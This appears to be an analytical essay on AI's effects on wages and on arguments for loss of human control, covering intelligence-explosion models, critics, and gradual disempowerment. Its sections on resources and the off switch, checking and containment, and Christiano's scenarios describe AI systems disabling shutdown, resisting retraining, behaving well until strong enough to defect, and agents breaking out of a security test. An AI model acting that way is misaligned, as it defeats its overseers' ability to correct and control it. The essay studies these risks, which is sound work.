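A popular argument for optimism uses comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. They gain when each concentrates on whatever it gives up least to produce.

Suppose that in one hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or design ten gardens, while a human can draft one contract or design half a garden. The AI gives up ten contracts for every garden it designs and the human gives up only two, so the human should design gardens. But the AI could do the human's hour of design work in three minutes. If AI time costs $2 an hour, a customer has no reason to pay the human more than ten cents for that hour. She would have earned two cents an hour drafting contracts, so she gains from specialising, as the principle of comparative advantage predicts, but she still earns too little to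 live on.

She would do much better if AI time cost $200 an hour, because her limit would then be $10. People who expect comparative advantage to protect wages are therefore relying on AI staying scarce and expensive. Restrepo makes a related point about trade between a small country and a very large one. If the large country produces both goods, it sets their relative price.

Barnett argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. If AGI can replace workers in every task, running more of it has the same effect as a huge increase in the labour force. Each additional worker adds less output when the supply of everything else is fixed. In the standard production function he uses, with a labour exponent of 0.6, a tenfold increase in labour alone cuts the wage by 60%.

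Other things would probably not stay fixed. AGI could help build factories and invent better technology, and Barnett thinks this may well keep wages up for many years. But he doubts that invention can continue forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would limit production. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario with the slowest automation.

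In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the shortage of labor raises the survivors' wages. AGI needs electricity instead of food, so starvation would no longer push wages back up. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These figures don't come from a model, and they depend heavily on how long technological progress can outpace scarcity.

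Ricardo had already described a similar case with horses. If a farmer could earn more by feeding fifty men's food to horses, he would replace the men. They would lose both their jobs and their food to the horses. In Barnett's version, computers outbid people for the land and energy that would have fed them.

Customers or governments might insist on human workers for some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Restrepo doubts that the preference for a "human touch" is so strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. This is a fair question about medicine, but people may care who serves as a judge or priest as well as how well they do the job.

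### What the models assume about machines and their owners

In all these models, machines do the work their owners assign them. Workers are worse off because the price of their labour falls and the income from the machines goes to other people. Redistributing money could therefore reverse the harm in principle. Suppose, in the earlier example, that machines come to do 90% of tasks and output per worker triples to $300,000. The average wage falls from $70,000 to $30,000, while the machines' owners receive $270,000 for every worker. If the government took 15% of that and shared it equally among workers, each would have $70,500, provided the tax didn't reduce output. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource whose returns everybody shares. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could also help workers considerably, though society would give up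 a growing part of its potential output.

Some older assumptions fail if AI can do every task, including Ricardo's belief that machines would always need people to make and run them and the hope that new tasks would give people work. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves deciding on a goal, typing, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before. An AI that had mastered all such abilities could do any new job as soon as the job was invented. The amount of work could still grow, but that growth would no longer create work for people.

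Redistribution would be more affordable than ever, since output would be enormous. But workers would have lost the power to demand it by going on strike. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". His model does not cover whether people could then keep their political influence.

As machines become more capable, much more depends on the assumption that they obey, although greater capability doesn't by itself make that assumption false. An economist can safely assume that a loom will obey. In Restrepo's model, AI comes to perform bottleneck work, including his examples of decision-making, policing and national security. The model has no variable for whether the AI follows orders.

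If AI can do every task, it can also do the research that improves AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, when capital does this research, the returns to labour and capital both rise, and with enough automation output approaches infinity in finite time. In Restrepo's model, the same change produces faster but steady growth. The results differ because Restrepo has compute grow at a rate set outside the model, while in Korinek and Suh's model rising output funds more capital, which speeds up the research again.

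## The argument from self-improving AI to loss of control

Economists who model machines doing research assume that the machines will keep working for their owners. The mathematicians and computer scientists who first wrote about machines overtaking people were less sure. The argument for worrying about self-improving AI combines their doubts about control with a claim about how fast AI could improve itself.

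### From Turing to Bostrom

In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said we should expect machines to take control. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not suggest that they would design their own successors.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about how slowly people think. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed out that even if people can criticise what a machine does, their criticism may come too late to matter. He warned that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared such machines to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, in which a couple wish for £200 and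 receive it as compensation for their son's death.

Good's 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" added the feedback loop. He called the machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often leave out when they quote him. He didn't explain how to make it docile. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that "extinction" would be a better word than "survival", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

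The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoners would have what felt to them like years to come up with helpful advice that would also set them free. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

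Two papers from 2008 supplied much of the present argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Each fission in the first nuclear reactor caused 1.0006 further fissions on average, so the reaction grew, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died out. He thought AI might have a similar threshold, so that a small gain in ability could lead to a very large one.

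Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together. He described a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. An AI that works on improving itself adds to that effort. He also proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. If that is true, a superintelligence would not be kind simply because it is intelligent.

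### Five claims, and what would make each one false

The argument needs all of the following:

1. **AI can do AI research.** This is false if some essential part of the research, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, continues to need people.
2. **The returns to that research are high enough for progress to accelerate.** This is false if each improvement becomes harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, or if a shortage of computing power or data holds the workforce back.
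3. **The resulting system's goals are not reliably the ones its developers intended.** This is false if developers find a way to instil the right goals that still works after many generations of AI have built one another.
4. **Human checking cannot keep pace.** This is false if developers slow down to the speed of their reviewers, or if AI systems that deserve trust do the checking.
5. **A system with the wrong goals can gain power and keep it.** This is false if people can contain it, if other systems of similar ability can stop it, or if it depends on human workers who can refuse to help.

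Moderate doubts about each claim combine into a larger doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gives every claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 33%. At 50% each, the figure falls to about 3%. But this estimate covers only one route to losing control, since a system that improved slowly could also have the wrong goals and evade its overseers.

### When progress speeds up and when it slows

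Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software quality here means how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of computers. If AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the research workforce.

Suppose r is 1.5. To double software quality once more, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, and so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last. The workforce is now twice as large, though, so the job takes only 0.79 times as long. With r at 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last, and even a workforce of twice the size takes 1.35 times as long to do it. In general, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

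**2^((1−r)/r)**

If the first doubling takes a year, the difference soon becomes enormous:

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Seventh | 71 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Tenth | 174 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| All ten together | 53 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

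Even the right-hand column is based on the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Progress still accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

Taken literally, the formula with r at 1.5 produces infinitely many doublings in less than five years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why this can't happen unless the time needed to go around the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. He uses a toy model, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them manage the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, so that computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Later doublings would have to take less than a microsecond, and nobody can build a chip factory that quickly.

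Ord thinks it more likely that the loop will shorten for a while and then reach a minimum length. Progress would first speed up, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. That ceiling could come from the laws of physics or, much earlier, from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data. Even so, AI could far surpass human ability before levelling off.

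### Estimates of the returns to research

Estimating r means comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and the data on both are poor. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, guessed that r was around 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would keep accelerating.

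*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes Epoch AI's estimates of r in three fields, which use the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, include values well below 1.

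Paper counts are a weak measure because much of the progress in language models came from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of a design feature inspired by computer vision researchers. They therefore tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year in logarithmic terms, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method has the opposite gap, because it leaves out academics whose ideas OpenAI used.

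A deeper problem is that most of these calculations describe AI systems becoming more numerous, while people who fear an intelligence explosion usually imagine AI becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill say that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably not change the world much. Smarter researchers might achieve far more than extra ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

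### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case. In it, 22 researchers ask whether years of AI progress could happen in months or less. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Korinek, the economist who modelled the collapse of wages. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

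They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

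Chan and colleagues estimate how fast such a workforce might accelerate progress. They set r at about 1.39, the average of Epoch AI's central estimates, and start from evidence that better software now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. In their model, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

That schedule depends on a questionable number. The averaged estimates imply that twice as many researchers working at the same time get about 2.6 times as much done. Growth economists usually assume they get less than twice as much done, because people duplicate each other's work. If r stays at 1.39 and twice as many researchers do exactly twice as much, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. This change delays the acceleration by half a year but does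 not prevent it, though a low enough r would.

The paper's conclusions are more cautious than this example. Chan and colleagues think AI could automate most AI R&D within a few years and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that period. They say productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would require. They describe the evidence for an explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed or indirect, but argue that the stakes justify preparing anyway.

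They expect benefits as well as risks, since medical cures could arrive years or decades early. They worry about losing human control, but also that dangerous technologies will arrive before society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They also fear that, even if AI stays obedient, a government or company could use it to turn a small lead into overwhelming power, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this.

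### Is computing power the bottleneck?

To improve AI, researchers have to run experiments, which require computing power. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have to happen with a roughly constant stock of computers. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, adding researchers without adding computers yields only a third of the benefit. Their central estimates of r would then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and about 0.6. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

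The correction assumes that AI researchers could partly make up for scarce computing power by working harder on fewer experiments. If they couldn't, progress would be limited to the growth in computing power, however large the workforce became. They might, however, find ways to learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions.

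Past data can't easily settle the matter, because computing power and software improved together. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring much bigger gains when developers have a lot of computing power. An estimate of r from years when computing power was growing fast may therefore be too high for a period when it isn't. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They admit that testing whether the discoveries hold up at the largest scale would require enough computing power to train a leading model.

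Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers now get around this by having models attempt mathematics and programming problems and learn from the successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well, since a program can often test whether a change improved a model, but it suits biology less because cells take time to grow.

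Training time could also slow self-improvement. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and having a million researchers would not by itself shorten a training run. They could improve an existing model in smaller steps or find ways to train more efficiently, but no one knows how much that would help.

The dispute over r is therefore largely about what to hold fixed. People who think the number of researchers is the main limit on progress can reasonably expect an explosion once AI removes that limit. If experiments are the main limit instead, progress should speed up for a while, then slow to the pace at which people build computers. Present evidence doesn't rule out either view.

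### Resources and the off switch

None of this explains why a highly capable AI would be dangerous. The usual explanation, which Russell gave in reply to Pinker, is that survival and resources help with almost any objective, malicious or not. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they are useful for reaching other goals, as money is for most people.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to discover a better battery material. The system has a 60% chance of succeeding if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20% chance that the engineers will switch it off first, so its overall chance of success is 48%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 60%. A system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. It would make the same choice if the task were to prove a theorem or write a symphony.

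Other instrumental goals follow in the same way. More computing power, more money and backup copies of the system running elsewhere would all help with the battery search. Omohundro added that such a system would protect its goals from change. His example was an agent that loves books and learns that someone plans to make it enjoy burning them. By its current values, that change would be a disaster. This is worrying for developers, because their main way of correcting an AI is to retrain it.

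*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of the argument. It proves that in simplified environments where an agent collects rewards, under certain conditions, most possible sets of rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open, which often includes not being switched off. The theorem is about agents that behave optimally, and it doesn't show that training produces such agents. The habits that real AI systems learn in training may have little to do with the best way to reach a goal.

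How strongly the argument applies therefore depends on the system and the task. An AI gains nothing from a second data centre if it only has to name the capital of France, but it has more to gain if it spends months on an open-ended project and can earn money or rent computers. The battery example also changes if the system treats obeying the engineers as part of its task, or if it expects them to catch it. Developers who want a safe system try to make one of these conditions true. The theory gives them a reason to expect that a system with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, but they can only find out whether a particular model does by running experiments.

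The battery system does not need a body either, since it could rent computers over a network and pay people to do the laboratory work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation during a security test coordinated with each other and broke into computers at the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that would be hard to shut down.

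### Checking and containing the result

Bostrom argued that ordinary testing might not reveal an AI's bad goals before they cause harm. A weak AI whose goals conflict with ours has good reason to behave well, since its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It may keep behaving well until it is strong enough to stop them, and then change its behaviour, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it looks, because an untrustworthy system that was waiting to act would produce the same record.

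Self-improvement makes checking harder. People who do less of the research lose the chance to notice problems, and in time they lose the expertise to do so. A system with the wrong goals could pass them on by tampering with the training of its successor, and Ord warns that a single such system might corrupt every later one. He also points out that larger jumps between models deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately dangerous ones.

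AI could also help with the checking. If it speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, overseers might keep pace. Chan and colleagues accept this, but note that developers still don't know how to rely on AI for oversight and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Relying on AI is also circular, as Good's condition already was, because people need a trustworthy AI to tell them whether they have built a trustworthy AI. They may be able to escape this circularity by using weaker, better-understood systems to check stronger ones, as long as the gap in capability stays small, but rapid self-improvement would widen that gap.

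A misaligned system that gets past its overseers still has to gain power. This step is probably the least certain part of the argument. An AI could be superhuman at mathematics and hacking for years before it was superhuman at everything, and people would use that time to strengthen their defences. Scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation would also slow it down, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Those delays matter less if the system can wait, or if governments and companies put it in charge of important things because it runs them well.

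### Thorstad on the evidence for an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof. They make the strong claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people, and he finds their arguments for it weak. Research normally gets harder. For example, the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of transistors on a chip has grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop growth.

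The increasing difficulty of research does not by itself defeat the argument, because r already accounts for it. The argument depends on whether research gets harder more slowly than the AI workforce grows. Thorstad's point about slow steps is more damaging, and the dispute over computing power has left it open.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in areas such as chess. Ord, though not replying to Thorstad, answers this kind of claim by pointing out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady progress in ratings is exponential progress in odds. But this reply does little to help believers in an explosion. If no scale for intelligence is more natural than the others, they can't justify choosing one on which future progress accelerates.

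Thorstad is right that nobody should expect an intelligence explosion. His argument is less reassuring about loss of control, because people could lose control of AI well before it had improved as much as an intelligence explosion would require.

### LeCun on language models and obedient machines

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He has long said that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of how the physical world works and cannot plan properly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different design that would predict the results of possible actions and choose among them.

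LeCun may be right that today's designs will stall. But an AI that lacked common sense about the physical world could still be good at writing code and running experiments on computers, the skills that matter most for AI research. Such a system might even help researchers find his better design. His criticism would then affect when the danger arrives more than whether it does. The criticism is stronger if choosing research directions requires abilities that language models lack, because AI research would then need people for longer.

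LeCun also disagrees about instrumental goals. In a public exchange with Russell and others in 2019, he said that a robot sent to fetch coffee might protect itself on the way, but would have no reason to once it had delivered the coffee, and you could then turn it off. He added that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His argument works for fetching coffee, but an instruction to keep making AI better is never completed, and that is roughly what AI companies intend to ask of their systems. The companies could break such work into short tasks with clear limits, and LeCun's argument is a good reason to do so. Safeguards are harder, because writing them requires solving Wiener's problem of saying exactly what you want.

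### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which happens slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

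Narayanan and Kapoor also think that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans are powerful because of their tools and institutions, and AI adds to those tools. They therefore want to prevent AI systems from acquiring power of their own through many ordinary precautions, such as monitoring, audits, fail-safes and giving a system no more access than its job requires. They don't expect perfect alignment and don't think safety should depend on it.

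On this view, an AI would never be in a position to destroy the world by obeying an order too literally. A system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail at small tasks first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. This is a serious reply to the older thought experiments, and it fits how hospitals and airlines adopt technology. It is less convincing against a treacherous turn, since a system that understood its instructions and passed every small test would gain the trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

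The slow spread of technology also gives less protection in AI research than elsewhere. Electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories to use it. An AI company can use its own systems first, and Chan and colleagues stress that it can automate much of its research before outsiders see those systems. It also has its own data, many clear measures of success and competitors to beat. A few companies could be using AI to build its successors while most of the world was still deciding whether to use it for routine tasks such as drafting letters.

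Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system built this way would still be unproven outside the company, and that people would still decide what to connect it to. That answer holds only if the company keeps the system in-house while it learns what the system can do.

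## Arguments that job loss could itself lead to loss of control

Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI leaves open whether people could keep their political influence once nobody needed their work. Several writers think they could not. In their view, automation could make people lose control of their future even if no AI system ever improves itself, deceives its developers or attacks anyone. If so, the worry about job loss is harder to separate from the worry about loss of control than it looks.

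### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and armies need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed matters more than deliberate influence, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

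As AI takes over people's work, companies and governments need people less, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. AI is also more effective than human staff at pursuing whatever the economy already rewards, including things that are bad for people. Whoever gains power in one area can use it in another, as the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect important decisions, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

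Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. Most people can buy things because they earn wages, so companies make what people want. If wages disappear, companies have less reason to do so. A company that insists on humans making decisions will also tend to lose to one that lets AI make them faster. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In "absolute" disempowerment, they can't afford necessities, much as in Barnett's argument about wages below subsistence.

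Harmful ideas used to have a natural limit, since a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems write, spread and consume could thrive even if it harmed people. One example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users' posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is thin evidence for a culture without people, since Sydney spread through posts by people who found it interesting.

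The argument about governments draws more on history. Rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police can refuse to fire on their neighbours. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make such refusals matter less.

Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because every system in this scenario could do exactly what its operators ask. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from displaced workers to gradual loss of control and concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after developers have built the AI, in how society uses it and how it meets people's needs.

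### A country that lives on AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare an economy that relies on AI instead of workers to a state that depends on oil revenue. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government that gets its money from oil gains little by educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs some people to run its wells and staff its army, and its oil may run out.

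Imagine a country with ten million workers and two taxes, 30% on wages and 15% on profits. AI doubles its output, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Profits | $400 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Tax on wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax on profits | $60 billion | $270 billion |
| Total revenue | $240 billion | $330 billion |
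| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 16.5% |

The government has more money than before, but it collects a smaller share of what the country produces, which can itself be a problem. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) describes a model in which automation raises output and wages but worsens the deficit, mainly because governments tax labour more heavily than capital.

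Now suppose that five AI companies each pay $40 billion of the tax on profits. If one of them threatens to move its profits abroad, the government could lose two thirds as much as it collects from all wages. A month-long general strike used to cost the government at least $15 billion in wage tax and stop most production. It would now cost $5 billion, and the data centres would keep running. The finance minister therefore has good reason to put the company's demands ahead of the workers'.

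People can still vote. Raising the tax on profits to 25% would bring in another $180 billion if the profits stayed in the country. That is $18,000 for each worker, when the average wage has fallen from $60,000 to $20,000. A party could easily win an election by promising this. The companies would lobby against it and threaten to leave, a familiar tactic. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) recall that after Australia proposed making platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement.

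In the old economy, people could resist a government that ignored an election result or postponed the next election. Workers could strike, taxpayers could refuse to pay and soldiers could refuse to shoot. If AI does most of the work and most of the policing, the government needs people only for their votes, and they have no other way to put pressure on it.

If the rulers and the companies' owners could still direct the machines and switch them off, most people would have lost control to other people, which is not a loss of control in the full sense. Kulveit and colleagues go further and expect even leaders to end up depending on systems too fast and complicated for anyone to follow. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that *The Intelligence Curse* doesn't mention extinction. The reply was that the essays were mainly for other readers, and that the case for safety work holds even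 if the risks are only catastrophic.

### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow loss of control in his forum post *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, he argues that AI will be very good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, so those goals will gradually displace the ones people care about. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, for example, and easier to make people say they are satisfied than to improve their lives. Police could lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. People might fix such problems for a while, but the fixes would eventually become too complicated to work out without AI.

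The second part adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training could produce them by accident. Like the system in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", they would behave well at first, making themselves useful until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. During a war or a natural disaster, their behaviour would change, and military leaders might find that their orders had no effect.

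Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the post misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second story, but he thought people would make the decisive mistakes before they appeared. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Neither story requires mass unemployment, because people could keep their jobs and salaries while AI took over the decisions.

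Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the two kinds of path "decisive" and "accumulative". A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, false information, surveillance and lost jobs, which most people treat as ordinary social problems. By contrast, the disempowered people that Kulveit and colleagues describe might live in an economy that looks healthy.

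AI harms that already exist could therefore contribute to existential risk without being existential themselves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such harms "risk factors", a term they take from Toby Ord. A war between great powers is a standard example, because it might not end civilisation but would make the use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely. Rivalry over AI could also raise existential risk by making countries less willing to cooperate. This weakens the distraction argument, since someone who works on surveillance or false information may also be reducing the risk of catastrophe. But showing that today's harms could lead to catastrophe is much easier than showing that they are likely to, and neither paper establishes how much they add to the risk.

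### When the lost jobs are in AI research

The two worries are linked more directly at AI companies, where automating AI research would both eliminate jobs and be the first step of recursive self-improvement. Replacing every researcher at the leading companies would barely change a country's unemployment rate, whereas replacing millions of drivers would be a far larger economic shock but do little to speed up AI.

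Kulveit and colleagues' argument about soldiers also applies to researchers. A company that needs its researchers has to keep them reasonably content, and they can refuse a project, resign or warn outsiders. Automating their work removes that check at about the time when the work becomes most dangerous.

If AI research is automated early and an intelligence explosion follows, the control problem could arise before most people have lost their jobs. Christiano expected that with fast enough progress, the basic problems in his post would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Gradual disempowerment requires slower progress, because companies and governments take years to reorganise around AI.

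### What the arguments borrow and what they drop

All of these arguments combine assumptions that the usual versions of the worries keep apart:

| Argument | What it takes from the job-loss worry | What it takes from the control worry | What it does without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people | People cannot win their influence back | Disobedient AI, sudden leaps |
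| *What failure looks like* | Employers and governments hand over decisions to AI | AI pursues the wrong goals, and some systems hide it | Mass unemployment |
| Accumulative risk | Lost jobs weaken society | The collapse is permanent | Superintelligence |
| The intelligence curse | Profits from AI replace wages | Most people can no longer correct those in charge | Disobedient AI |
| Automated AI research | AI replaces one small profession | Progress outruns human checking | Mass unemployment |

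The robot uprising contributes very little. Its hatred and its revolt are missing from every row, although Christiano's second story keeps its armies.

### Can people stop it?

States already support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and children. Pensioners can't go on strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues add that when nearly everyone depends on state support, the government gains economic power over its citizens. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state's goodwill.

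Oil states are the nearest test of this argument, and their record is mixed. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore wrongly counts Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

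Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt, and AI policing might remove that fear. Norway's example suggests that good institutions may also protect citizens. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But only about 30% of Norway's state revenue comes from oil, and no one has yet seen what happens when a democracy barely needs its taxpayers.

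Voters could also act early. The token-tax paper proposes taxing AI now, while governments still have reasons to look after citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also proposes redistribution in response to the fear of disempowerment, especially for people who lose their jobs, and political remedies for the rest of the problem. A later government could repeal an early tax, but it would have to take benefits away from people used to receiving them.

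Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate resistance. He says Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition. He expects social conflict to begin when people merely anticipate advanced AI, and thinks this conflict could redirect or reverse its spread. This is a fair criticism of any account in which society moves towards disaster with little conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that whoever holds back loses out to competitors. A country that keeps people in charge could fall behind its rivals. Neither side has measured whether competition or resistance is stronger, and a society could go through years of upheaval and still lose control.

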